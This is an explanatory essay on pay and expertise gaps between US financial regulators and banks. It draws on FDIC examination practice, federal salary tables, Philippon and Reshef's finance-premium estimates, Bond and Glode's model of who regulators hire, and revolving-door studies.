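# Pay and expertise gaps between regulators and the firms they regulate

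## What regulators need to know and how their staff are paid

A regulator is a public body with legal power over private firms. Banks, stock exchanges and nuclear plants all answer to one, and governments have recently begun to set up bodies that watch the companies building the most capable AI systems. Some of these newer bodies can test and report but cannot fine anyone, so "overseer" is a better word for the whole group. People often complain about two gaps between overseers and firms. The pay gap is the difference between what a regulator pays a worker and what that worker could earn at the firms it regulates. The expertise gap is the difference between what a firm's staff know and its systems record about its activities, and what its overseer can find out and understand. It is not obvious that the first gap causes the second, or that both leave the overseer at the firm's mercy, though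 people often assume so.

### What the work requires

A regulator sets rules, examines firms, investigates suspected breaches and penalizes those it can prove. Each task requires different knowledge.

To write a rule, officials need to know how firms in general do business, where the harm comes from, and how firms will react to the rule. They need less of this knowledge if they write the rule loosely. US law requires the banking agencies to set standards for safe lending, but *Loans* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, gives no acceptable ratios or limits, on the ground that regional economies and individual loans vary too much. Each bank's board writes its own lending policy, and the examiner, rather than the official who drafted the rule, has to know enough to judge whether that policy is realistic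 and whether the bank follows it.

An examination is a routine inspection that doesn't require suspicion of wrongdoing. According to the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), the agency conducts a full on-site examination of each bank it supervises at least every 12 months, or every 18 if the bank is small and sound. Examiners rate six things from 1 (best) to 5: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then weigh the six against each other, with special attention to management, to give the bank an overall rating. This rating is not an average or the result of any other formula, so it depends on the examiners' judgement.

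An investigator starts with a suspicion and has to reconstruct what happened, which requires knowing the business well enough to notice when a record that should exist is missing. To penalize a firm, regulators need proof and some idea of what the penalty will do. For example, the FDIC can issue a temporary order requiring a bank to stop a practice immediately, but an official who chooses the wrong practice or the wrong time may hurt the depositors the order was meant to protect.

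### One examiner and one loan book

Economists use the term information asymmetry for a situation in which one party to a dealing knows more about it than the other. Bank lending is a simple example. Loans make up most of a typical bank's assets and usually carry its greatest risk of loss, so the FDIC has its examiners spend much of their time on them. The bank's loan officers have met the borrowers and seen their premises. The bank has also graded its own loans, sometimes relying on the same officers who made them. The examiner arrives later and has a legal right to see every record and question every employee, but doesn't have time to do all of this.

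So the examiner reads only a sample of the loan files. Bank examiners call the percentage of a given type of loan that they will review in detail "loan penetration" (FDIC Office of Inspector General, 2022). Suppose a bank has 2,000 business loans and has graded 40 troubled ones as sound. If the examiner reads 100 files chosen at random, she will pull two of the 40 on average, and there is about a one in eight chance that she will pull none.

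Two changes make her position much worse. First, if the bank chooses the 100 files, it can give her 100 good ones, and she learns nothing about the other 1,900. The FDIC's *Community Reinvestment Act* (2006), an older manual chapter on whether banks serve their local communities, recommended random selection over letting management pick the files for this reason. Second, the examiner may be new to this kind of lending. If she recognizes only half of the bad loans she reads in a random sample, her chance of finding none rises from one in eight to more than one in three, even though she has the same powers and the same files.

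In practice, examiners don't sample loans purely at random. Under FDIC guidance, as the agency's Office of Inspector General describes it, examiners should make a "risk-focused and forward-looking" selection, so a good examiner looks first where trouble is likely. This works better than random sampling only if she knows where trouble is likely, so she needs expertise both to choose the files and to read them.

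### The ordinary scale and the agencies outside it

Most US federal office workers, about 1.5 million people, are on a single pay scale, which the Office of Personnel Management administers and describes in its overview, *General Schedule*. The scale has 15 grades, and an agency grades each job by its difficulty, responsibility and required qualifications. A new graduate typically qualifies for grade 5 (GS-5) and someone with a master's degree for GS-9. Each grade has ten steps, each worth roughly 3% of salary. An employee with acceptable performance waits one year for each of the first three step increases, two years for each of the next three and three years for each of the last three, so it takes 18 years to go from the bottom to the top of a grade. Promotion to a higher grade is faster, if a higher post exists.

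Staff also receive a locality payment, a percentage of base pay that reflects what other employers in the area pay. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists it as 33.94% around Washington, and FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) lists it as 46.34% around San Francisco. The base rates in the table below come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026).

| Grade | Base pay, step 1 | Washington, step 1 | Washington, step 10 |
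|---|---|---|---|
| GS-5 | $34,799 | $46,610 | $60,593 |
| GS-9 | $52,727 | $70,623 | $91,815 |
| GS-13 | $90,925 | $121,785 | $158,322 |
| GS-15 | $126,384 | $169,279 | $197,200 (cap) |

The cap in the last row matters most for specialists. No one on the scale can earn more in base and locality pay than Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists that level at $197,200. In Washington, a GS-15 reaches the cap at step 6, after seven years in the grade, and the remaining eleven years of steps add nothing. Without the cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000. Employees reach the cap sooner where other employers pay more, because locality payments are larger there. In San Francisco, a GS-15 reaches it by step 3, after two years.

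Managers can start a recruit above step 1 for superior qualifications, and OPM can approve special rates for occupations that agencies struggle to fill. But pay overall is tightening. The scale rose by 1% in 2026, with locality percentages unchanged (OPM, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*). In August 2026 President Trump announced a freeze on base and locality pay for most civilian staff in 2027, though the rates become final only with an executive order, usually in December (Federal News Network, *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027*, 2026). Trump told Congress in a letter that without the freeze, locality pay would rise by an average of 20.6% and base pay by 3.1% (quoted in MeriTalk, *Trump Freezes 2027 Civilian Federal Pay, Carves Out Law Enforcement Increase*). The pay law makes those increases automatic unless a president overrides them. The 20.6% roughly indicates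 how far locality pay has fallen behind the law's formula, but it is an average over the whole civil service and a poor guide to the gap for bank examiners or software engineers in particular.

Many financial regulators are exempt from ordinary federal pay rules. *Financial Regulators* (2007), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, covered ten of them, three of which no longer exist. It traced the exemption to a concern that ordinary federal pay would make it hard to recruit and keep critical staff. Congress therefore let these agencies set their own pay, and told most of them to keep it in line with one another's so that they would not compete for the same people. The US Code's *Comparability in compensation schedules* (2019) lists the FDIC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and four smaller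 agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission have had similar powers under separate laws since 2002, and the Federal Reserve Board also sets its own pay.

A separate pay scale isn't always higher. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has its own "General Grade" scale, but its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), for the Dallas area, has the same $197,200 cap.

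In the United Kingdom, each government department sets pay for its staff below the Senior Civil Service, within limits that the centre of government issues each year. All European Union institutions pay their officials on the same scale, which has numbered grades and seniority steps within each.

### Four conditions that people run together

Low pay at a regulator sometimes leads to high turnover, turnover to a lack of expertise, and lack of expertise to dependence. Any of these problems can also occur without the others, though critics tend to mention them together as if each led to the next. A remedy for one may therefore do nothing for the rest.

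A regulator can pay less than industry without losing staff or expertise. A reactor engineer paid the most the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows might well earn more at a power company. If she likes the work and stays for twenty years, the agency keeps an expert despite the pay gap.

High turnover can have causes other than pay. The FDIC sets its own pay, yet it shrank by 20% in 2025, from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Of those who left, 593 took the deferred resignation that the government offered to federal staff in general, and another 289 took early retirement or a payment to leave. The FDIC's higher salary scale did not prevent these losses, because the government wanted fewer employees. The scale had not guaranteed enough examiners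 before the cuts either. According to Axios' *Watchdog warns DOGE cuts threaten financial system* (2025), the FDIC acknowledged that staffing problems had affected the timeliness and quality of its examinations of Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023.

Regulators often lack expertise after examiners leave, because a new FDIC examiner needs three years of training. In a 2026 survey that Alix reports in *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover*, 35% of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with earlier years, as did 42% of those whose main regulator was the FDIC. These figures should be read with some caution because they are the impressions of the people being examined. Expertise can also fall short without any change in staff or pay. When banks adopt a new technology, an examiner with thirty years of experience in commercial lending becomes a beginner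 in one part of her job.

An overseer is dependent when it cannot reach or check a judgement without information, tools or interpretation from the party it oversees. Even an expert loan examiner has only the bank's word to go on if the bank withholds its files, and the FDIC tells examiners who meet such obstruction to take it to their regional office. An overseer that lacks knowledge may be able to get it from somebody other than the firm. For instance, the FDIC can accept a state regulator's examination in alternate cycles for sound banks. Every examiner depends on the bank in a weak sense, because she starts with its records. The degree of dependence matters, and so does whether she has a second source, such as an outside appraisal of the property behind a loan. The loan book alone can't show how missing expertise turns into dependence.

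### Protection from pressure

Much of the effort to make regulators trustworthy has gone into formal insulation, the rules that protect an overseer from pressure, such as fixed terms, separate funding and conflict-of-interest limits. The FDIC has several such rules. No more than three of its five board members may belong to the same political party, and its staff must avoid any communication with banks that could suggest politics had influenced an examination.

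Rotation is another such rule, meant to stop officials from growing too close to one firm. A 2024 GAO review, covered in American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, found that the FDIC rotated the examiners in charge at large banks but didn't require rotation for the case managers who supervise those banks. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had policies for rotating theirs every five years. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still lists bank supervision as an area the FDIC should strengthen promptly, partly to reduce threats to its independence. But rotation can also deprive an agency of knowledge, since a manager who has followed one bank for eight years may be too friendly with it but may also be the only person at the agency who understands its loan book.

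Formal insulation from pressure removes reasons for an examiner to overlook a bad loan she has recognized, but it doesn't directly help her recognize one. In the invented example above, the novice who missed half of the bad loans had no improper motive, so a longer term of office or a stricter rule on conflicts of interest would not have made her better at spotting them. Such protections might still have helped her indirectly, by making it safer to admit that she didn't understand a file and to hold up approval until someone explained it. But if the only people able to explain it work for the bank, she still has to rely on the bank's account of itself.

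## How large the pay gap is at financial regulators

By one measure, top executives at US financial firms earned more than 60 times as much as top regulators in 2005. By another, the average employee of a US bank regulator earned 2.7 times as much as the average bank employee in 2012. Economists calculated both figures from actual pay data, but they used different comparators, the private employees whose pay is compared with regulators' pay.

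An examiner deciding whether to stay will think about the best job she could get elsewhere. That job is unlikely to be chief executive of a bank, and even less likely to be bank teller, so neither comparator is quite right for a question about hiring.

### Pay in finance since 1909

Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared the average full-time wage in American finance with the average in the rest of the nonfarm private sector for each year from 1909 to 2006. Finance workers earned over 50% more than other workers until 1933. They lost most of this lead by 1950 and the rest by 1980, but by 2006 they earned 70% more.

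Part of the lead reflects education, since finance workers are more likely to have studied beyond high school, and more educated people earn more in any industry. Philippon and Reshef therefore calculated what finance would have paid if its workers differed from others only in education. Actual pay stayed close to this benchmark from 1950 to 1990, but by 2006 it was about 50% higher. People usually quote this figure as the finance premium.

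Some of the pay gap may exist because finance hires abler people, in ways that years of schooling don't capture. To check, Philippon and Reshef used a government household survey that records the same person in two consecutive years, and looked at people who moved into or out of finance. For 2001–2005, they estimated that the same person earned about 6% more in finance, or roughly 16% more after correcting for people whom the survey had put in the wrong industry. A simpler comparison of similar people in the same survey gave a premium of just over 20% in 2000. These estimates are probably too low, because the survey records very high salaries only up to a ceiling. Still, they are less than half of the headline 50%, so it seems safer to treat 50% as the top of a range.

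They also compare finance workers with engineers, which is more relevant to a regulator hiring technical staff. Among those with postgraduate degrees, the two groups earned about the same until 1980, after which finance workers earned increasingly more.

The pay premium for top executives in finance over those in other industries reached 250%. The larger size of financial firms explains about 50 percentage points of that. But the executive data cover very few companies, with only five financial firms in the sample from 1998 to 2005.

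Part of the 50% premium compensated workers for jobs that had become less secure and pay that had become more uneven and more concentrated late in a career. Philippon and Reshef modelled a cautious worker choosing a thirty-year career. Given how steeply pay rose later, such a worker should have accepted a starting wage in finance 15.5% below that of other industries in 1991–2005. Actual starting wages were 9% to 16% higher than in other industries. This leaves a premium of 24% to 31%, about half of the total, that neither education nor risk explains. The model may give risk too much weight, because its worker can't save. The unexplained half could plausibly be what economists call rent, which is pay beyond what it takes to attract a worker. A firm that can't fully monitor its traders may have to offer them bonuses above that level.

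Philippon and Reshef calculated that top executives in finance earned 10 times as much as the highest-paid career regulators in 1980 and over 60 times as much in 2005, or 40 times without bonuses. They used this gap to support their conclusion that regulators could not have attracted and kept highly skilled financial workers.

This conclusion goes further than their data. The 50% premium compares finance with other private industries, and doesn't directly show how pay in either compares with pay at a regulator. For top regulators they used the pay scale of the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior career managers, though several financial regulators could pay more. That scale ends at $228,000 in 2026, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES*, whereas the SEC could pay its senior officers up to $318,642 in 2025. The highest-paid financial regulator in 2004 was Timothy Geithner,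 then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who earned $310,000, according to American Banker's *What Bank Regulators Made in '04* (2004). Even if top regulators earned twice what the scale implies, the executives still earned 30 times as much in 2005. The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't cover examiners.

The data also stop just before the financial crisis. Philippon and Reshef predicted that if the post-crisis rules took hold, the excess pay would disappear over the next five to ten years. Their 50% estimate therefore comes from a boom under light regulation, and shouldn't be applied to 2026 without newer figures.

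### Regulators who earn more than the average banker

Paul Kupiec, a former bank regulator at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Money in Banking* (2014). According to *Banking Salaries* (2014), a summary of his report, the average US bank employee received $69,266 in 2012, including bonuses and benefits. At the OCC, the FDIC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, fewer than 7% of employees earned under $50,000, and at the FDIC and the Bureau 68% earned over $100,000. Business Insider's *The Average Bank Regulator Is Makes More Money Than The Average Banker* quotes Kupiec writing in the Wall Street Journal that average compensation at the three agencies exceeded $190,000. That is 2.7 times the average for bank employees. The ratio was 2.3 before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation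 after the crisis.

Kupiec also claimed that average pay at the regulators was higher than at 99.9% of banks. That figure counts each bank once, so a rural bank with a dozen staff has the same weight as JPMorgan.

Critics replied that Kupiec had compared regulators with the wrong workers. In *Are banking industry regulators actually overpaid?* (2014), ThinkAdvisor argued that a regulator matching small-bank tellers' pay would attract small-bank tellers, and questioned how they would handle the "London Whale", JPMorgan's huge trading loss in 2012. The article's figures for average pay at three large firms appear below, next to Kupiec's $190,000.

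| Comparator | Average pay | Regulators' $190,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All US bank employees | $69,266 | 2.7 |
| JPMorgan | $122,000 | 1.6 |
| Morgan Stanley | $291,000 | 0.65 |
| Goldman Sachs | $383,000 | 0.5 |

The pay gap changes sign between the second and third rows. These multiples are rough, because the averages may not all include the same benefits. ThinkAdvisor also doubted the $190,000 figure, and used the agencies' budgets to calculate average salaries about level with JPMorgan's $122,000. Benefits probably explain some of the difference, since Kupiec seems to have included them and salary averages exclude them.

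An overall average can mislead even if every job pays the same at banks and regulators. Suppose clerks earn $40,000 and specialists $150,000 at both. A bank with 80 clerks and 20 specialists pays $62,000 on average, while an agency with 10 clerks and 90 specialists pays $139,000, or 2.2 times as much.

Kupiec anticipated this, writing that one would expect the agencies to employ many low-paid workers too, but they don't. If he means that they have few low-paid *jobs*, he is only restating the problem with his average. His evidence on particular jobs is better. Secretaries at the OCC earned $79,182 on average, drivers at the FDIC $82,130, and human resources trainees at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau $110,759. It is hard to believe that banks paid their secretaries and drivers that much, so Kupiec is probably right that the agencies overpaid for support work.

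Kupiec's case is much weaker for specialists, as he partly concedes. He complains, in a passage that ThinkAdvisor quotes as possibly a fair point, that the agencies raised everyone's salary instead of targeting hard-to-fill posts. As a result, he says, attorneys and economists with banking experience had the smallest premium over comparable private jobs.

The large-firm averages aren't a good comparison for examiners' pay either. Goldman's $383,000 includes its best-paid traders and dealmakers, and JPMorgan's $122,000 includes tellers. An examiner of large banks would more likely move to a risk or compliance department, and neither average shows what those jobs pay.

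### What the regulators pay now

All four main US financial regulators can pay well above the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale. The table compares three Washington posts they advertised in 2026 with grade 15 of that scale.

| Employer and post | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule, grade 15 | $169,279 | $197,200 |
| FDIC, senior review examiner | $186,206 | $257,500 |
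| Federal Reserve Board, senior policy analyst | $140,500 | $250,400 |
| SEC, senior lawyer writing rules | $174,859 | $292,300 |

The figures for the three posts come from FDIC's *Senior Review Examiner, CG-570-15 Job in Washington, DC* (2026), Federal Reserve Board's *Sr. Financial Institution Policy Analyst* (2026) and SEC's *Senior Special Counsel Rulemaking Job in Washington, DC* (2026). The advantage over the ordinary scale is largest at the top of each range. The FDIC examiner's pay starts about 10% above the bottom of grade 15 but can reach 31% above the grade's cap. The OCC caps total pay at $311,400 in 2026, according to an OCC job notice.

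The SEC sets starting salaries by a formula that credits past experience, and its *Compensation Overview* says the result is usually below the top of the pay range. The same page lists basic pay of $113,183 to $191,752 for a grade 14 employee in 2025. Location pay for the New York office added 37.95%, for a total of about $156,000 to $265,000.

New staff are paid well by government standards. The OCC's *Entry-Level Bank Examiner* lists a starting salary of $58,000 before locality pay, compared with $34,799 for a graduate who starts at the bottom of GS-5.

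The comparison with the private sector again depends on the firm. Goldman's average in 2014 was higher than the top of every range in the table, even though those ranges reflect twelve more years of pay rises. JPMorgan's average in 2014 was below the bottom of every range. The private figures are too old to measure today's gap, but they show how much pay can differ between two large Wall Street employers.

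Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) paid an average salary of just over £71,000, according to an undated column by Kevin O'Donnell in Financial Planning Today. O'Donnell calls this more than double the national average and generous by civil-service standards, but neither comparison involves the London banks and asset managers that might hire FCA staff. Philippon and Reshef cite research that found a growing pay premium for finance workers in the UK, where deregulation was similar to America's, but not in France or Germany. So a British regulator may well pay twice the national average and still pay less than its staff could earn in the City. The FCA had also abolished its bonuses, and O'Donnell suspected that it was raising salaries to compensate. If so, comparing only salaries before and after that change would overstate how much some employees' total pay rose.

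### One specialist with two offers

A hypothetical specialist who checks banks' models of trading risk earns $220,000 at the FDIC in Washington, near the middle of the range for a senior review examiner. A large bank offers her $250,000 to work on similar models. The bank's figures are assumptions, as are the pensions and hours at both employers, but they show how the gap changes as each part of the job is counted.

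| Counted so far | FDIC | Bank | Bank's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $220,000 | $250,000 | 14% |
| Plus bonus | $220,000 | $350,000 | 59% |
| Plus pension | $253,000 | $362,500 | 43% |
| Per hour worked | $137.50 | $143.28 | 4% |
| Less a discount for job risk | $137.50 | $134.68 | −2% |

The bank would pay her a $100,000 bonus in a normal year, and the FDIC pays none. Her government pension is worth 15% of salary for each year she works, while the bank would put 5% of her salary into a retirement account. She works 40 hours a week at the FDIC and would work 55 at the bank, for 46 weeks a year at either. Philippon and Reshef estimated that the rise in unemployment risk in finance since the 1970s justified about 6 points of extra pay. Taking 6% off the bank's package for this risk leaves the FDIC slightly ahead.

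Adjusting for hours narrows the bank's lead more than any other adjustment, but it is also the most debatable. Dividing pay by hours assumes that she values her free time at the same rate as her working time. If she has a mortgage and doesn't mind long days, she will care about the $109,500 a year by which the bank leads after pensions, because the FDIC won't pay her for the 15 hours a week she saves. The result also depends on the assumed hours and bonus. If she worked only 50 hours a week at the bank, it would stay ahead by 8% after the discount for job risk. With a bonus of $200,000, it would be 25% ahead even at 55 hours.

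The discount for job risk is also questionable, because it compares finance with other private industries rather than with a government agency, and the FDIC lost a fifth of its staff in 2025. If she no longer thinks her present job is safer, the discount disappears and the bank job is worth 4% more.

Other benefits matter only to some people or only in some years. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, gives new parents 12 weeks of fully paid leave, according to its benefits page. For someone earning $220,000, that leave is worth about $51,000 in the year they take it, minus the value of any paid leave a bank would have offered.

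She may also prefer the work. In a stylized example in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), workers would give up $150,000 a year to be regulators rather than bankers, though the agency still hires the less able ones because the abler ones cost it three times as much. A preference a third as strong would be worth $50,000 a year to her. If she also valued her 690 extra free hours at $90 each, the two together would make up for the $109,500.

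## Who joins a regulator, who leaves and why

If a specialist likes working at a regulator, the regulator can hire her without matching a bank's pay. The earlier example of workers who would accept lower pay to be regulators comes from the finance economists Philip Bond and Vincent Glode. They argued that this preference also has a drawback, because a regulator with limited money will choose to hire the less able people.

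### Why a popular job can end up with weaker staff

In their model, workers are either able or less able, and each chooses between a bank and a regulator. At the bank she oversees an investment project, which succeeds or fails. At the regulator she investigates a banker, and either finds out whether he misbehaved or learns nothing. Able workers succeed more often, but each type has the same chance of success in both jobs, so neither type is better suited to one job than the other. Competition between banks pushes a worker's average pay up to what she earns for the bank. Anyone who works at the regulator also gets an intrinsic benefit, such as pride in public service, worth the same amount of money to everyone.

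Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a bank and the intrinsic benefit is worth 20. The table does not yet include anything a banker could gain by misbehaving.

| | Able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average pay at a bank | 80 | 50 |
| Least the regulator must pay | 60 | 30 |
| Regulator's cost per success | 75 | 60 |

An able worker costs the regulator twice as much as a less able one but succeeds only 1.6 times as often. With a budget of 3,000, the regulator can hire 50 able workers and expect 40 successful investigations, or hire 100 less able workers and expect 50. It therefore hires less able workers until there are none left, then spends any remaining money on able ones.

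This happens because the discount is a fixed sum. The regulator pays *qp* − Δ per worker, or *p* − Δ/*q* per success, where *q* is the chance of success, *p* the value of a success and Δ the intrinsic benefit. The benefit of 20 lowers the cost per success by 40 for a less able worker but by only 25 for an able one. Without it, both would cost 100 per success, and the regulator would have no reason to prefer either.

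In Bond and Glode's model, a larger budget wouldn't close the gap in ability between regulators and bankers. The regulator would hire more people, but it would still start with those who cost least per success. Regulators are therefore less able than bankers even when they have more money than banks.

Opportunities to misbehave can reverse the result. If bankers expected to gain 25 on average from misbehaving, after allowing for penalties, banking would be the more attractive job by 5. The regulator would then have to pay the able worker 85 and the other 55, or about 106 and 110 per success, so it would prefer the able one. Bond and Glode suggest that this may be the case with police forces and criminals. For finance, they assume that the intrinsic benefit is larger than the expected gain from misbehaving. They think this is realistic but don't measure it.

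In a version of the model where workers dislike risk and employers can't observe ability, banks also pay bonuses for success, which attract people confident of succeeding. Regulators in this version mostly hire less able workers and so offer safer pay.

### Booms and mid-career moves

Suppose a boom raises the value of a successful project from 100 to 120. A bank will now pay the less able worker 60, so the regulator must pay her 40 rather than 30. Its budget of 3,000 then pays for 75 investigators instead of 100, and they complete 37.5 successful investigations instead of 50, while the number of bankers to investigate has grown. Bond and Glode conclude that misbehaviour rises in booms and, for the same reason, when a government cuts the regulator's budget.

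They also conclude that the most able regulators leave first. When there are only two levels of ability, this matters only if the regulator had some able workers to begin with. Losing staff can also lead to further losses, because weaker enforcement makes misbehaviour more profitable and banking more attractive, which raises the pay the regulator has to offer. Two countries with similar regulatory budgets could therefore end up with very different amounts of misbehaviour.

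In another version of the model, the benefit of working at a regulator is training rather than pride. A less able worker would earn 50 at a bank in each half of her career, 100 in total, and would learn nothing there. The regulator pays her only 43, but gives her an even chance of becoming able by mid-career. If she does, a bank will pay her 80, compared with about 69 at the regulator, so she moves even though moving costs her 9. If she doesn't, the bank offers only 7 more than the regulator, so she stays. The second half of her career is therefore worth either 71, after the cost of moving, or 43, an average of 57. Her expected total is 100, the same as at the bank, so the regulator can hire her for less than a bank would pay, but it loses her if she becomes able.

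Bond and Glode warn that blocking such moves would make young recruits more expensive. In this invented example, starting pay would rise only from 43 to about 43.5, because the able worker gains just 2 or so from moving, after the cost of the move. The increase would be larger if regulators had more to gain from leaving.

### What "efficient" means here

Bond and Glode prove that this allocation of workers is constrained efficient, which means that no planner with the same regulatory budget could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If a planner swapped five able bankers for eight less able regulators, and each group succeeded four times on average, banks would earn as much as before and the regulator would complete as many investigations. But the regulator would have three more bankers to watch, so each banker would be less likely to be caught.

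Bond and Glode take the regulator's budget as given, so their proof doesn't address whether a government should spend more on regulation. They also assume that a bank's profit on a successful project equals the project's whole value to society. If banks profit partly by leaving losses to taxpayers, the proof no longer applies, and society may gain from moving talent out of banking.

### How far to trust the model

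The most important assumption for the expertise gap is that a large enough number of less able people can replace an able one. Eight investigators who succeed half the time will find as much as five who succeed 80% of the time, but only if they fail on different cases. In the earlier loan-book example, the novice missed bad loans because she didn't know that kind of lending. A second novice with the same training would probably miss many of the same ones. Bond and Glode acknowledge that their result requires some substitution between workers. This requirement seems reasonable for routine loan files but much less so for a bank's trading models, because ten people who don't understand a model may do no better than one.

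The result also depends on able workers not enjoying regulatory work much more than others do. If the benefit were worth 32 to the able worker and 20 to the other, the regulator would pay 60 per success for either. If the difference were any larger, it would prefer the able worker. Bond and Glode show that their result can still hold if people enjoy successful investigations in particular, as long as part of the benefit is the same for everyone. But they knew of no systematic evidence on public-service motivation among financial regulators.

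Real agencies also pay largely by grade, whereas the model lets them pay for results. Suppose the agency in the example had to pay everyone 45. The less able worker, who needs only 30, would accept, and the able worker, who needs 60, would refuse. The agency would end up with the same staff as in the model, but for a different reason. If the pay rule keeps able people out, relaxing it could bring them in, but if Bond and Glode are right, the agency would use its new freedom to hire more of the less able. So even solid proof that regulators are less able than bankers, which Bond and Glode treat as a widely held perception, wouldn't show whether higher pay limits would help.

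### What regulators' CVs show

Evidence on who leaves is scarce because general labour surveys include very few bank examiners. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used CVs from a professional networking site to follow the job moves of about 34,000 people from 1988 to 2013. These people had all worked for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the former Office of Thrift Supervision or a state banking department.

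Among people who worked for a regulator at some point in their careers, more left for private jobs in good times. Outside recessions, about 3.5% of the sample made this move each year in the 1990s, and about 3% in the 2000s. Before the financial crisis, exits fell by about 1.35 percentage points around a recession, while moves into regulation rose by only 0.15 points. These figures understate turnover among serving staff because they are percentages of everyone in the sample with a current career, including people who weren't regulators that year. Even so, people in a matched sample who never worked for a regulator changed jobs more than twice as often as those in the regulators' sample moved between sectors.

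This fits the model, but it would fit almost any theory in which banks hire more when they are doing well. The model's more distinctive prediction is that the best people leave regulators during booms. Lucca and colleagues, who had the largest set of careers available to test this, found no support for it. They compared people who had a master's degree, doctorate or law degree with everyone else, and the flows of the two groups were about equally sensitive to recessions. This doesn't refute Bond and Glode's prediction, because a degree is a crude measure of ability.

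Better-educated employees stayed at a regulator about two years less than others, compared with a median stay of six years. Stays also became shorter over time. Of those who joined in 1988, about 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with an estimated 64% of those who joined two decades later. Some of this decline may reflect how people write CVs, since a short job from 1988 is easier to leave out than one from 2008.

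On average, people first joined a regulator more than nine years after the earliest entry on their CVs. This also fits the training version of the model poorly, because in that version nobody moves from a bank to a regulator in mid-career. Bond and Glode suggest that bankers who have already made money may care less about pay and more about public service, but they don't develop this explanation into a full model.

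### Favours or skills

The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. One view, often called "quid pro quo", is that regulators do favours for firms that might hire them. The other, "regulatory schooling", is that firms hire former regulators for what they learned in the job. That gives regulators a reason to master the rules and enforce them strictly, but it may also give them a reason to make the rules complicated, so that their knowledge is more valuable.

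A rule that delays examiners' moves to industry may discourage favours to firms, but it doesn't replace the knowledge an examiner takes with her when she leaves, and it may deter recruits who were counting on a later move.

Lucca and colleagues reasoned that if regulators got industry jobs by doing favours for banks, fewer would leave for industry when enforcement was heavy. They counted severe public orders against banks, such as orders to stop a practice, by agency, state and year. An increase in enforcement of one standard deviation, about seven orders, went with a rise of roughly 1.7 percentage points in the rate at which people joined regulators and 0.3 points in the rate at which they left. The rise in exits is evidence against the favours explanation, but Lucca and colleagues call their test "naïve". It would count an examiner as strict even if she was strict with nine banks and lenient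 with a tenth that later hired her. Heavy enforcement also tends to come when banks are in trouble, and troubled banks may need former regulators regardless of what those people did in office.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied, from 2001 to 2015, US financial firms whose executives had worked for the Federal Reserve, the SEC or one of four other regulators. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% if the hire was a board member or one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three brought no average rise. For a bank worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, far more than the new executive is likely to be paid. Former regulators also earned a salary premium.

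Investors might value a hire for either skills or favours, so the share price doesn't show which the firm gained. The firm's later behaviour is more informative. Shive and Forster found that in the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average and firms borrowed less relative to their size. A firm that had gained leniency would more plausibly take greater risks. The timing is also consistent with a regulator pressing the firm both to reduce risk and to hire someone who knew how.

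The effects disappeared when the former regulator came from an agency that didn't oversee the firm. This is limited evidence that skills explain the effects, because knowledge of an agency's rules and friends inside it would both help little at a firm it doesn't oversee. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could count only public actions, so they concluded only that any favours were not flagrant. Their sample consists of executives, whose moves may differ from those of ordinary examiners.

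Pay records offer better support for the view that regulators do favours for firms that might hire them. Under US law, federal employees above a certain salary may not contact their former agency about its business for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just below this threshold, as they would if people avoided raises to escape the restriction. The effect was concentrated at agencies with broad regulatory powers. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), the researchers' summary in ProMarket, reports that regulators who stayed just below the threshold also pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the compliance costs of many rules.

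The bunching is good evidence that outside jobs influence people while they are still in government. It also suggests that contacts are part of what they hope to sell, since a ban on contacting the agency would matter less to someone selling only technical knowledge. It is harder to know whether the leniency was a favour, because someone who thinks most rules are too costly might both write cheaper ones and plan to work in industry.

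Kalmenovitz and colleagues also simulated tightening these restrictions and found that it would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14%, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. This makes Bond and Glode's warning about recruitment somewhat less worrying. But 0.14% is an average over the public sector, and the people put off could be those with the best outside options, whom a regulator may most want to hire.

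Research on agency heads points the other way. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traces the careers of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before, and 64% did so afterwards. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under revolving-door heads than under others. Their rules were also more likely to be complex, as the less flattering version of the schooling explanation would predict, since complex rules make a regulator's expertise more valuable to firms. The comparison accounts for differences between agencies and between years, but presidents may choose heads with business experience for jobs that already call for more enforcement.

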